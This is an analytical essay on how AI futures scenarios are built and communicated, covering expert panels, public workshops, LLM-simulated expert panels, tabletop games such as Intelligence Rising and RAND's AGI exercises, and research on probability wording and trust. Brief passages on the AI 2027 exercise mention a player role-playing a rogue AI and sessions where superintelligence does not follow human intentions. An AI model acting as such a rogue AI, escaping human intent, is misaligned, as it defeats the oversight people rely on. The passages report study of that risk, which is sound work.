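Labour economists can be reluctant to describe the job market of 2030 because they would first have to decide how good AI will be. *Threshold 2030*, a two-day conference in Boston in October 2024, spared them that decision by providing three scenarios with different levels of AI capability. Convergence Analysis organised the conference with Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute. About 30 economists, AI policy specialists and forecasters worked out what each scenario would mean for the economy, drew diagrams of causes and effects, and turned some of their expectations into forecasting questions.

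This division of labour lets people contribute what they know. Two economists who disagree about when AI agents will arrive can still compare their views on how the agents would affect clerks' wages. The division also makes the source of a disagreement easier to find, because a dispute about wages can't stem from different assumptions about the technology.

The drawback is that the AI specialists' conclusions shape the economists' work but aren't revised in response to it. An economist might conclude that firms will adopt AI so slowly that investors lose patience, which would reduce investment and slow AI progress, but she can't change the level of capability she was given. The OECD's experts described the same kind of link when they said a plateau would imply a collapse in investment. A ministry that uses this design should therefore send the economists' conclusions back to the AI specialists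 for a second draft.

### What 32 members of the public thought

For its 2023 scenarios, GO-Science commissioned a public engagement exercise from a research company, Thinks, with support from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body. Thinks recruited 32 people in three locations, with varied backgrounds and opinions on AI. Each attended two workshops.

In the first workshop, held in person, participants ranked four factors: safety, capability, use, and constraints such as regulation or limited access to computing power. They then discussed the five scenarios and reconsidered their ranking. In the second, held online, they reviewed the researchers' analysis of the first workshop and discussed who should do what about the risks and opportunities.

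Participants agreed that safety came first. They wanted AI capable enough to be useful, but with safety measures in place before capability increased. They found risks easier to imagine than benefits. Their worries included mass unemployment, more sophisticated crime, the loss of skills and social contact, and gains that go mainly to large companies. They wanted the government to stop firms from making people redundant, and they wanted those who profit from AI to pay for retraining displaced workers.

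| Scenario | How plausible participants found it |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Largely plausible; some thought it had already begun |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Inevitable, including the public backlash |
| AI "Wild West" | Somewhat plausible if the government regulates badly |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Opinions differed |
| AI Disappoints | Opinions differed |

Participants liked the *AI Disappoints* scenario best. "The others were more gloomy," one of them remarked. This preference is not good evidence that the public wants AI to disappoint, because GO-Science had left out largely favourable scenarios. Participants could choose only a world with weak AI or one of four in which stronger AI caused serious trouble. Organisers explained several times why the scenarios were gloomy, but GO-Science admits that the design probably influenced the answers. The design does not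 fully explain them, however, since participants had expressed more concern than excitement about AI before they saw the scenarios.

A group of 32 is better for finding out what concerns people have than for measuring how common those concerns are. If one person in ten has a certain worry, a random group of 32 has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one person who has it (1 − 0.9³²). But if half the group wanted a ban on some use of AI, an estimate for the whole population would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points even if the group were a random sample, which it was not. GO-Science acknowledges that the exercise was smaller and quicker than it should have been, and that participants did not receive the preparation they would have had in a full deliberative process. Experts it consulted wanted a large-scale public dialogue to follow.

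The 2026 set does not seem to have included a public engagement exercise. GO-Science describes its evidence as coming from desk research, workshops with experts and peer review, and its contents page has no counterpart to the earlier chapter on public engagement. Yet the office warns that public trust could be one of the most important factors in how widely people adopt AI. A few workshops with the public would have been a cheap way to learn what that trust depends on. GO-Science could also have used them to present *Augmented Growth*, the new and more favourable scenario, and find out whether people still prefer weak AI when they have a better alternative.

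### When lay people write the scenarios

Kimon Kieslich, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Natali Helberger asked people to write scenarios themselves. For *Anticipating Impacts*, 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators each wrote a story about how generative AI could harm the news environment and what might be done about it. For *My Future with My Chatbot*, 106 people in the United States wrote short stories about personal chatbots, choosing whether the effects were good or bad, and explained which of their values were at stake. The researchers then sorted the effects into themes and compared them across groups of writers.

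People who write their own stories can raise issues that no expert had listed. If the labour ministry asked a hundred clerks to describe a working day in 2030, some might write about software that monitors how they correct its mistakes, or about having to explain why an insurance claim was refused when no colleague understands the reason. Neither appears in a count of lost jobs, but both could affect whether clerks cooperate with the new systems, and so how fast firms adopt them.

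Asking people to write short stories is a good way to gather material, but it can't produce a scenario set on its own, because story writers seldom have to keep wages, tax receipts and chip supplies consistent with one another. People who enjoy writing will probably contribute more than people who don't, and may have different worries. Researchers also still decide which themes to keep, so the writers have no further influence unless somebody brings the results back to them.

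For *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), Julia Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos had GPT-4 write pairs of stories about harms from generative AI. In each pair, one story was set without the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act and the other with them. The study's 234 participants rated the stories for severity, plausibility, the scale of the harm and its effect on vulnerable groups. They thought the rules would help with harms to labour and well-being but do little for social cohesion or security. These ratings measure how convincing people find the policy in a story, so if GPT-4 overestimated what a label on AI-generated text achieves, the ratings would reflect that error.

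### The same people, loud voices and familiar futures

The circle of people who work on AI scenarios is small. Of the 18 people on the Centre for Future Generations' list, five also appear on the OECD list for September 2023. Two of those five, Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, later wrote the OECD's trajectories with colleagues. Docherty had also advised GO-Science in 2023. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who commented on the Centre's drafts, wrote AI 2027 with three others. The Centre's team also belonged to a network, founded by Convergence Analysis, whose members regularly criticised one another's scenarios.

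Documents overlap in the same way. Hobbs and colleagues thank the writing team of the International AI Safety Report for its input. Their paper then contributed to the 2026 edition of that report, according to a notice on the page of the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. GO-Science cites that edition in its 2026 scenarios. A reader who finds similar futures in all three documents may think three groups reached the same conclusion independently.

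When experts estimate a number, correlated errors limit how much a larger panel helps. If the errors of *n* equally accurate experts have an average correlation of *r*, their average estimate is as informative as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.2, a panel of 20 is equivalent to about four independent experts. With 0.5 it is equivalent to about two, and enlarging it to 100 hardly helps. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI scenarios, but it is unlikely to be near zero among people who read the same reports and discuss them with one another.

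The overlap is understandable because few people know both AI and scenario methods, and those who take part in several exercises can pass on what they learned. An organiser could still reserve a third of the places for people who have never worked on AI scenarios, such as insurers or hospital managers, and ask for their expectations before showing them anyone else's.

Group dynamics can further narrow the range of views a panel expresses. Ross and Ross summarise the criticism that consensus in expert workshops may reflect the views of the majority or a few dominant people, and that organisers rarely document dissent. Seniority makes this worse in government, where a junior analyst may not want to contradict the official who writes her appraisal. As a simple precaution, the chair can have everyone write down an answer before anyone speaks, then start the discussion with the answers furthest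 from the middle.

Voting gives quiet people the same weight as loud ones, but it favours futures that many people already find easy to picture. Some of the OECD's experts suspected that AI safety had scored well in their own survey partly because people could grasp the concept, and that risks might have outscored benefits for a similar reason. The survey also listed twice as many risks as benefits. A vote on scenarios, like the one GO-Science held in 2023, has the same weakness. If 60 experts each choose five scenarios from 13, a future that eight of them consider vital and the rest have never thought about gets eight votes, compared with an average of 23. The organisers could keep one place in the set for a scenario with few but strong supporters, provided those supporters can explain how it would come about.

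### Panels of simulated experts

Ross and Ross propose replacing much of this work with a language model. They use Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview to simulate all five members of an expert panel on Germany's energy transition up to 2050. The simulated experts cover policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the European and global context. The paper had not been peer reviewed when it appeared in April 2026.

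The simulated workshop has five phases:

1. The panel settles the scope and the rules.
2. It chooses the factors that matter.
3. It defines a few states for each factor, such as low, medium and high.
4. It agrees on the cross-impact scores and on how confident it is in each.
5. It sets the starting situation, the forbidden combinations and rules for change over time.

For each decision, the model writes a position for every expert and then a debate among them. The instructions require criticism and discourage quick agreement, but the debate has to end in one outcome with reasons. A cross-impact balance analysis turns the scores into possible paths to 2050. The model then plays a panel of stakeholders who weigh criteria such as public acceptance against speed of construction and choose a path. Finally, simulated experts translate that path into numbers, such as carbon prices, for energy models.

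The procedure saves time. The German application used 15 factors with three states each, which requires 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 scores. A human panel would need more than 31 hours at one minute per score, and most panels would want longer. Analysts can also rerun the procedure with different experts or assumptions, and people can overrule a decision at any point. An outsider can look up the reasons given for any score in the full transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words. Most workshops leave a far smaller record, although reading all of this one would take about 17 hours at 250 words a minute.

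The German case, which Ross and Ross call a proof of concept, shows that the procedure can run from an opening question to inputs for a model. To find out whether the scores are any good, a researcher would still have to compare them with those of human experts or with later events. The written reasons are weaker evidence than they look, because a language model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong score as easily as for a right one.

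The simulated experts are also far from independent. One model writes all five parts, so a mistake about hydrogen costs can turn up in every expert's reasoning. The debate may sound lively because the instructions ask for disagreement. Ross and Ross mention using a different model for each expert, which should help somewhat, but models trained on much the same texts will share many errors. A model also has little information about events after its training data ends. This matters much more for scenarios of advanced AI than for energy scenarios, because missing a year of AI news can make the starting point obsolete.

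Simulated stakeholders raise a further problem that better models would not solve. Suppose a model could predict exactly what a group of clerks would say about the ministry's retraining plan. The ministry would gain useful information, just as it would from a perfect opinion poll before an election. But people would still insist on holding the election, because voting gives them power over the result. Real clerks can refuse to take part, change their minds after hearing the evidence, complain that the ministry asked the wrong question, and later hold it to its promises. A simulation can't do these things for them, so a union would have good reason to feel insulted if the ministry told it that a simulated union representative had accepted the plan.

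The 32 people in the British workshops had no power over the result either. That is a fair criticism of the workshops and a reason to involve people earlier. For the ministry, a simulated panel is probably most useful as a rehearsal. The ministry can use it to find confusing questions and likely objections, so that the clerks can spend the real Saturday workshop on things the ministry couldn't have worked out without them.

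## Role-play and tabletop games

A *tabletop exercise* is a facilitated game in which people play decision-makers inside a scenario. Their choices determine part of what happens, so nobody knows the ending in advance. For example, one player runs an AI company and wants to beat its competitors, while another leads a government that wants to slow them all down. Participants in workshops and expert panels, by contrast, comment on a course of events that somebody else writes down.

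Suppose the labour ministry's storyline has insurers dismissing clerks throughout 2028. The ministry plans to refund half the severance pay of any firm that dismisses clerks after 1 January 2029 and sends them on a course. A writer who decides what every actor does will probably leave the layoffs in 2028, but a player who runs an insurer and has to cut costs will soon notice that she should wait. She delays the year's layoffs until the first week of January, and the colleges have to take all the clerks at once.

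Games differ in how much the organisers fix beforehand:

| Format | What is fixed | What is open | Who decides what an action achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free role-play | Roles and starting situation | Almost everything else | The facilitator |
| Rule-based game | Roles, resources, turns and possible technologies | The players' choices and the events that follow | Rules, dice and the facilitator |
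| Crisis discussion | The scenario, including the crisis | The response | Often nobody, because the players only make recommendations |

In free role-play, a union could call a general strike, and the facilitator would decide on the spot whether it succeeded. In a rule-based game, the union might need a certain influence score before it could call one. Fixed rules make games easier to compare, but they can block moves the designers never considered. In a crisis discussion, the strike has already begun when the session starts.

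### Intelligence Rising, turn by turn

*Intelligence Rising*, a game about a race to develop advanced AI, began as free role-play and later gained fixed rules. Shahar Avin, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page tried an unstructured exercise in July 2017, and the project took shape in 2018, still without fixed rules. In 2019 a five-day workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave the game a formal structure. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox had tested it at more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants by early 2020, when they described it in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (2020). An online version followed during the pandemic.

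There are usually four teams. Two play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years:

1. The teams negotiate.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions and describes them in its own words. It might blockade a port or recruit a competitor's researchers. The limit of two forces it to neglect something.
3. Each team also divides its research capacity among projects on a *technology tree*, a chart of which advances depend on which earlier ones. It can keep its actions or its research secret.
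4. The facilitator resolves all the choices at once, so no team can react to the others' moves within a turn. The results depend on each team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power, and often on dice.
5. The facilitator narrates what happened. New AI products bring harmful side effects, which lower a score for global stability unless somebody deals with them.

Every second turn, a dice roll adjusted for circumstances such as unemployment decides an American presidential election.

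Radically transformative AI, at the top of the technology tree, would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team is about to deploy such a system, the facilitator nearly always offers it the chance to wait. If the team goes ahead, it rolls for safety. When several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system prevents a good ending. If each system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending falls to 49 per cent with two systems and 34 per cent with three. This rule makes a close race more dangerous than a clear win. Close races may be more dangerous in the real world too, but companies that share safety research would succeed or fail together more often than the separate rolls imply.

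The facilitator still has a lot of power under these rules, and may have to decide within minutes whether an American president could nationalise Microsoft. Moving from free play to a structured game reduced this power somewhat, but also turned some of the designers' opinions into rules.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported on a board-game version that takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the creators, said they had spent a lot of time trying to shorten it without success. He and his colleagues also consider in-person games more instructive than online ones.

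### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

The main study of the game is *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), which covers 43 games, or almost 200 hours of play, from September 2020 to July 2024. The peer-reviewed version appeared in the journal *Futures* in 2025.

The evidence is what three facilitators remembered, with some help from notes. They had filled in a form after only 17 of the games and written reports for clients after about a quarter. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any games, gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms. Each then listed answers to three questions about lessons, recurring behaviour and changes in their own views. They grouped the answers in a joint session, which produced twelve clusters of recurring behaviour. The study's statements about what happened "in most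 games" are therefore based on the facilitators' impressions rather than a count.

The facilitators remembered the following patterns, among others:

- **Espionage.** Governments, and often companies, stole AI secrets, and many teams behaved well in public while cheating in private.
- **Blocs.** Players of the Chinese government and a Chinese company often planned their moves around the same table, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams.
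- **Attacks by the runner-up.** In quite a few games, the side that was losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system.
- **Late policy.** Some government players were still working on misinformation while companies pursued large-scale automation of jobs.
- **Broken agreements.** Few games had an agreement to slow down or to develop AI jointly, and in those games somebody usually defected.

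No team ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. Some games did include an earlier pause in development, and these often ended better.

The study reports several limitations. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, supplied the evidence and co-wrote the paper. They regularly exchanged experiences, so their memories are not independent. Paying clients booked about half of the games. Most players were young, educated and affluent, and came from Europe and North America. In 25 of the games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The game did not include start-ups as main actors, although, according to the study, they make some of the most innovative AI products.

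### RAND's two-hour crises

RAND's "Day After AGI" games are crisis discussions. In the versions about American national security, players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and presents a crisis that also signals movement toward a world transformed by AI. The players work out what it means, discuss options that their staffs have supposedly prepared, and agree on a recommendation. Two hours are enough for a game, partly because players don't have to develop any technology or outwit another team.

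The games run on a platform called Infinite Potential. Girven, who works on it at RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios within a year, totalling more than 1,400 hours of players' time. That comes to about 13 players per game. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

The scenario closest to the labour ministry's concerns appears in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*. This 2026 report covers 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026, some about an economic crisis and others about business and civil society. Games typically had 10 to 16 players, including former officials, business leaders and AI policy experts from the United States, Europe and Asia.

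Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining or unemployment insurance could respond. They expected income tax receipts to shrink just as demand for public spending rose, and worried that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist governments. They found no easy answer to competition with China, since fast adoption could worsen unrest at home and slow adoption could lose the race. RAND recommends monitoring the labour market in real time and having parliament approve emergency funds in advance, to be released when job losses cross a threshold. This closely resembles the two-stage trigger that would suit the ministry.

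A second RAND report also covers 26 games, held between June 2025 and February 2026 and based on five scenarios, including a cyberattack and an energy crisis in Europe. The two reports may cover fewer than 52 separate games, because their dates overlap and both include the business and civil society scenario. The 17 games in a RAND report on Europe may overlap with these too.

Seven more games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, dealt with foreign interference. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China exploits American anger about AI and lost jobs in a campaign that escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to identify who was responsible in time to respond. RAND concludes that attribution is too slow and that federal and state officials need better ways to coordinate.

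Notetakers in these games use a standard template. For the 26 economic and social games, an internal AI tool then combined the notes, and people checked the result. This is a reasonable way to find recurring themes, but it could easily lose an idea that came up only once, and an original idea may be more useful to a ministry than a worry everyone already has.

### The exercises behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project developed its own four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people alongside its storyline. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, play begins in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The team chose this moment because it was the last in the story that felt anywhere near a robust prediction. The story is based on trends up to that point, but the outcome after it depends heavily on what governments and companies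 decide.

*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes one session from a player's perspective. About a dozen people took part, playing roles that included the US president and a chief of staff. One man represented the entire AI safety community, and the narrator played a rogue AI. Having one player represent a whole community makes the game manageable, but that player can make up his mind in a minute, while the real community's members disagree in public. The AI's behaviour also depends on what a human player thinks a rogue AI would do.

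Most sessions end with superintelligence. The AI follows human intentions in some sessions but not in others. Every session includes cyberattacks, some include fighting in Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a world war.

The project's "About" page says that more than a dozen exercises informed the scenario and that the team has run over 30 in total, while AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* puts the number that informed the scenario at about 25. The team says the exercises forced it to be much more concrete than people usually are in such discussions and gave it a better sense of the strategic situation. It doesn't name any event in the story that changed because of a game. Readers therefore can't tell, for example, whether the theft of the American model is in the story because players kept choosing it or because the writers already expected it.

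### What a game can show

The designers of Intelligence Rising built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say so, and then report that companies outpaced governments in most games. The second statement is weak evidence about real governments, because the rules already favoured that result. Several other patterns have a similar source:

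| Reported pattern | Rule or ruling that favours it |
|---|---|
| American elections disrupt long-term strategy | An election takes place every second turn |
| Nationalising AI companies is harder in the United States than in China | Facilitators make the American team pass extra checks |
| Cyber espionage is widespread | Teams have a score for cyber power and may act in secret |
| Agreements to slow down attract defectors | The facilitator may ask each party in private whether it will cheat |
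| Humanity's survival comes down to chance | The game usually ends with a dice roll |

These rules may well be realistic, but that would be because of what the designers knew about politics and technology. Running the game 43 times adds little evidence that the rules are realistic.

Even the broken agreements are weaker evidence against cooperation than they seem. If four parties have signed and each independently has a 25 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68 per cent. A facilitator would remember that somebody usually defected, although three-quarters of all decisions were to comply.

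The refusal to delay deployment is more interesting, because the facilitator explicitly offered the choice and many players cared about AI safety in their own lives. But they knew that the game would be over by evening. Unlike a real company, they would not have to live with the consequences of deploying a dangerous system, and they had little reason to protect their team's reputation. Deploying one also made the last half-hour more exciting. Players may also have done what they thought a reckless company would do, in which case the result mainly reflects their opinion of AI companies.

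The same problem affects the portrayal of China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that China usually acted more predictably and responsibly than the United States, and that they have become more accepting of a Chinese victory in an AI race, especially if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states. But none of the game locations they list is in China, and the players came predominantly from the United States and Europe. The facilitators noticed that many players were less comfortable in Chinese roles. They were therefore observing how Western players imagine the Chinese government.

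More games would not solve this. If teams in 40 independent games had been offered the chance to wait and none had taken it, the true rate of waiting would be below about 7 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But the games of Intelligence Rising had the same core rules, the same three facilitators and similar players, so a mistake in any of these would affect every game. Cyberattacks are common both in these games and in the AI 2027 exercise, but this is unsurprising because the AI 2027 exercise begins just after China has stolen a model.

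Defenders can reply that the games are being judged on something they were never meant to do. Avin ranks participatory methods, including role-play, as perhaps the most promising tools for exploring AI futures, as opposed to predicting them. *Rehearsing the Future* argues for tabletop exercises as practice, in which people play adversaries and allies, discover their blind spots and try out ways to coordinate. CSER, the Cambridge centre where much of the work took place, says on its *Intelligence Rising* page that the game should help decision-makers test their assumptions.

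The reply is convincing when games are used to find possibilities. Only one player needs to find the flaw in the ministry's severance refund, and the ministry can then check it by reading its own draft, whether or not that player was typical or knew it was a game. The reply is less convincing for training, because players can learn the wrong lesson as thoroughly as the right one. Officials who have watched several treaties collapse in games because of a private invitation to cheat may give up too soon on a real treaty. The facilitators had the impression that playing changed some people's beliefs considerably, but they left measuring such effects to a separate study.

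Some published claims go beyond identifying possibilities and training players. The briefing slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, promise "dynamics and decision junctures representative of the future of AI tech development", but nobody could know whether they are representative. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call agreements that protect the autonomy of rival states "often a necessary condition" for the best outcomes. They also advise governments to consider strict regulation before there is compelling evidence of harm, and to examine nationalisation early. There are serious arguments for all of these positions, but playing the game does not strengthen them.

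RAND's reports sometimes present players' opinions as facts in a similar way. One headline finding is that the American tax system "isn't built for an AI economy". Players may be right, but testing this would require calculating tax receipts under different levels of employment. The report on foreign interference says that players "found" that hostile narratives succeed because their audiences already distrust the government and AI companies. No such audience took part, and the scenario assumed from the start that the campaign would work. RAND also chooses scenarios in which AI advances faster than governance, so the warning that AI could outpace every tool of government partly repeats the starting assumption.

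Crisis discussions are better evidence about the participants, because everyone responds to the same events. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a scenario that RAND ran four times, in which players advise on a robot insurgency. In another set of games, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who expected the first country to build it to gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, even if that meant bypassing normal procedures. The games don't settle who was right, but a government that discovers such a disagreement in a two-hour game can work on it before a crisis leaves less time to clarify what people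 mean.

Organisers could learn more about causes by changing one rule at a time. The ministry might run four games in which insurers know about the severance refund a year ahead and four in which they hear of it on the day it starts. Two facilitators would each run half of each set. If mass layoffs in January occur only in the first set, the early announcement probably caused them, at least among these players. Eight games are too few to estimate how often real insurers would do the same, so the ministry would still have to ask some of them.

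## Communicating uncertainty to readers of scenarios

People who play a game or sit on a panel know where the resulting scenario came from. Most readers don't. Suppose the labour ministry publishes its scenarios, and a newspaper prints one sentence: "By 2030, AI agents do 30 per cent of clerical work." To use that sentence sensibly, a reader would also need to know that:

- it describes one way the future could go, and nobody predicts it
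- the writers are fairly sure that firms will buy more AI agents, but the 30 per cent is a guess
- the scenario leaves out recessions and new laws
- the writers finished it two years ago.

The usual disclaimer, "this is not a prediction", covers only the first point, and writers sometimes leave even that unclear. GO-Science's 2026 report includes the disclaimer, but one of its key findings is that AI capabilities "will continue to increase", which is a forecast. GO-Science also expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI. In the *Open Frontier* scenario, many companies and countries compete at that level, so the report implies that this scenario is less likely than some of the others, but readers who go straight to the scenarios will miss this.

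### Probability words and numbers

Organisations often express probabilities in words, which feel more natural than numbers. The IPCC gives its probability words fixed meanings. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand these words as intended. In the study, 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they estimated the probability that its authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant. One group had no guidance, while another could look up the IPCC's definitions at any time. The table shows how many readers gave a range that lay entirely within the definition.

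| Term | IPCC definition | Without definitions | With definitions available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 4.6% | 7.5% |

This test is strict, since someone who takes "very likely" to mean 85 to 98 per cent fails it. But readers' best estimates also often fell outside the IPCC's range, always on the side nearer 50 per cent. The researchers had rewritten four of the sentences to use each term equally often, which made some of them awkward. In one, it was "very unlikely" that heatwaves "will not continue" to become more frequent. However, readers' interpretations of a term did not differ systematically between sentences.

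*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues) extended the research to 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. According to Fordham University, the great majority of respondents took "very likely" to mean around 70 per cent. Printing the numbers next to the word in every sentence doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms. It also made readings more similar across languages, according to *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016).

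Readers who could open a table of definitions still misread probability words, and numbers inside the sentence helped more, so the lesson for scenario writers is mostly to put the number next to the word. If a ministry calls mass layoffs "very unlikely" and explains on page 80 that this means under 10 per cent, many readers will probably assume a much higher figure. *Verbal probabilities* notes that people interpret vague words differently depending on how severe or memorable the consequences are, so "unlikely" could suggest one number when the subject is office rents and another when it is human extinction.

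Another remedy is to redefine probability words to match how people already use them. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) found that readers understood such definitions better than the official ones. In one comparison Budescu reports, the new definitions matched about 40 per cent of readings by Australian and British participants, against 26 per cent for the IPCC's. Part of the gain may come from wider ranges for the extreme terms, which match more readings but tell readers less.

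### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Officials may worry that publishing a range will make people stop trusting them. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with five experiments on 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The text gave either a single figure, the figure with a range, or the figure with a statement that it could be somewhat higher or lower. The scores below combine the three topics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

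| Text about unemployment | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,484,000 people | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The same, with "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000" | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The same, with "it could be somewhat higher or lower" | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no statistically significant difference to trust, but the vague statement clearly reduced it. Across the first four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a vague statement by 0.55. In the fifth, 1,531 visitors to the BBC News website rated an article on unemployment. Those who saw a rate of 3.9 per cent with a range of 3.7 to 4.1 thought the figure less certain, but did not trust it or the statisticians any less. The word "estimated" had almost no effect in any of the experiments that included it, so a ministry that writes "an estimated 30 per cent" communicates almost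 no uncertainty.

These experiments were about present facts, and most of the ranges were narrow. The range around the number of unemployed people extends only 5 per cent either way, while "somewhat higher or lower" could mean almost any difference, so readers had good reason to trust the vague version less. In the third experiment, however, van der Bles and colleagues told participants that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. This very wide range did not measurably reduce trust, but the same range without the central figure did. A scenario set without likelihoods is a little like a range without a central figure, although readers may apply other standards to a future they can't check.

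*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports two later studies, which also found that admitting uncertainty without quantifying it lowered trust in the information more than giving a range did. The ministry should therefore give a range for its clerical figure if it can, rather than call it "highly uncertain". If its experts cannot agree on a range, it can print two, perhaps 5 to 15 per cent from the economists and 30 to 60 per cent from the AI specialists.

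### Vivid stories and early dates

Most scenarios are presented to readers as stories, but none of these experiments used stories. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters judged an event more likely when the question supplied a cause for it, so a vivid storyline may reduce the benefit of giving a careful range beside it.

Making a future vivid can make it feel closer without changing people's views on policy. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments, on science funding and satellites, in which a language model helped people imagine how a policy could affect their own lives. They felt 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations closer to the issue than people who had read a short text by experts. The effect on their attitudes to the policy was less reliable. In the first study, a fixed delay of 14 months made the consequence easier to imagine but also gave participants a specific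 claim to reject. Feeling close to a future is different from thinking it likely, so these results don't show whether vivid stories distort people's probability estimates.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang on how the date in a forecast affects readers. In March 2024, they told 2,440 American adults that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions. Different groups were told this would happen by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and one group was given no date. The date made no meaningful difference to when people expected job losses or to their support for retraining and a basic income. Only the 2060 group was significantly more worried than the group without a date, possibly because 2060 seemed more credible. According to the same summary, shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious,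 which is hard to reconcile with that result.

An early date may therefore make a scenario somewhat less credible to the public, though reactions to a paragraph in a survey are weak evidence of how people would react to a storyline that takes hours to read.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reported larger shifts among 89 people surveyed before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026. The event was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20 per cent lowered it. The survey had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to come, and Soares had a stake in the result.

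The survey asked about the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment *if AI development continues unimpeded*. The median answer afterwards was 70 per cent. The paper's abstract gives this figure as the estimated risk "from advanced AI", without repeating the condition in that sentence. A summary of a scenario that depends on the government doing nothing could easily omit that condition too.

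No published experiment seems to have measured how reading AI 2027, or any other full-length AI scenario, affects people's probabilities. It wouldn't be hard to run one. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed people before and after giving them one of several briefing packets at random, including a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe risks. A similar study could compare a full storyline with a one-page summary of the same events.

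### What each format shows and hides

| Format | What readers can see | What they can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on sliders or a radar chart | How scenarios differ on the chosen axes | Causes, and anything without an axis |
| Year-by-year story | The order of events and why one leads to another | Other routes to the same ending |
| List of assumptions | What the writers took for granted | How much the outcome depends on each assumption |
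| Branching endings | A decision that could change the outcome | Branches that nobody wrote |
| Probability distribution beside the text | How unsure the forecasters are about a date or quantity | Weaknesses in the model that produced it |

GO-Science's 2026 set has a radar chart for each scenario, with the six scores marked on spokes and joined into a shape. People tend to read a larger shape as a better result, but a high score for security is good while a high score for labour displacement is bad. The written description of the *Slow Burn* chart even calls the scenario "weak" in displacement, although this means fewer people lose their jobs. The ends of the scale can also mislead, because a 1 for adoption still means widespread use of AI and a 5 for security still allows some malicious use.

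The shape's area also depends on the order of the axes, because the area is proportional to the sum of the products of neighbouring scores. For *Transformation Economy*, the published order gives scores of 3, 1, 4, 5, 4 and 1, which produce a sum of 54. Swapping capability and adoption gives 5, 1, 4, 3, 4 and 1, which reduces the sum to 42 and the area by 22 per cent, although no score has changed. Six sliders, one below the other, would show the same information without this problem.

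A list of assumptions is most useful when it explains what would change if an assumption were wrong. GO-Science assumes that more capable AI leads to wider use, and explains that fewer people might lose their jobs if adoption lagged. It also warns that a shortage of energy or computing power could limit AI use in many futures, but readers can't tell from this warning which storylines would have to change.

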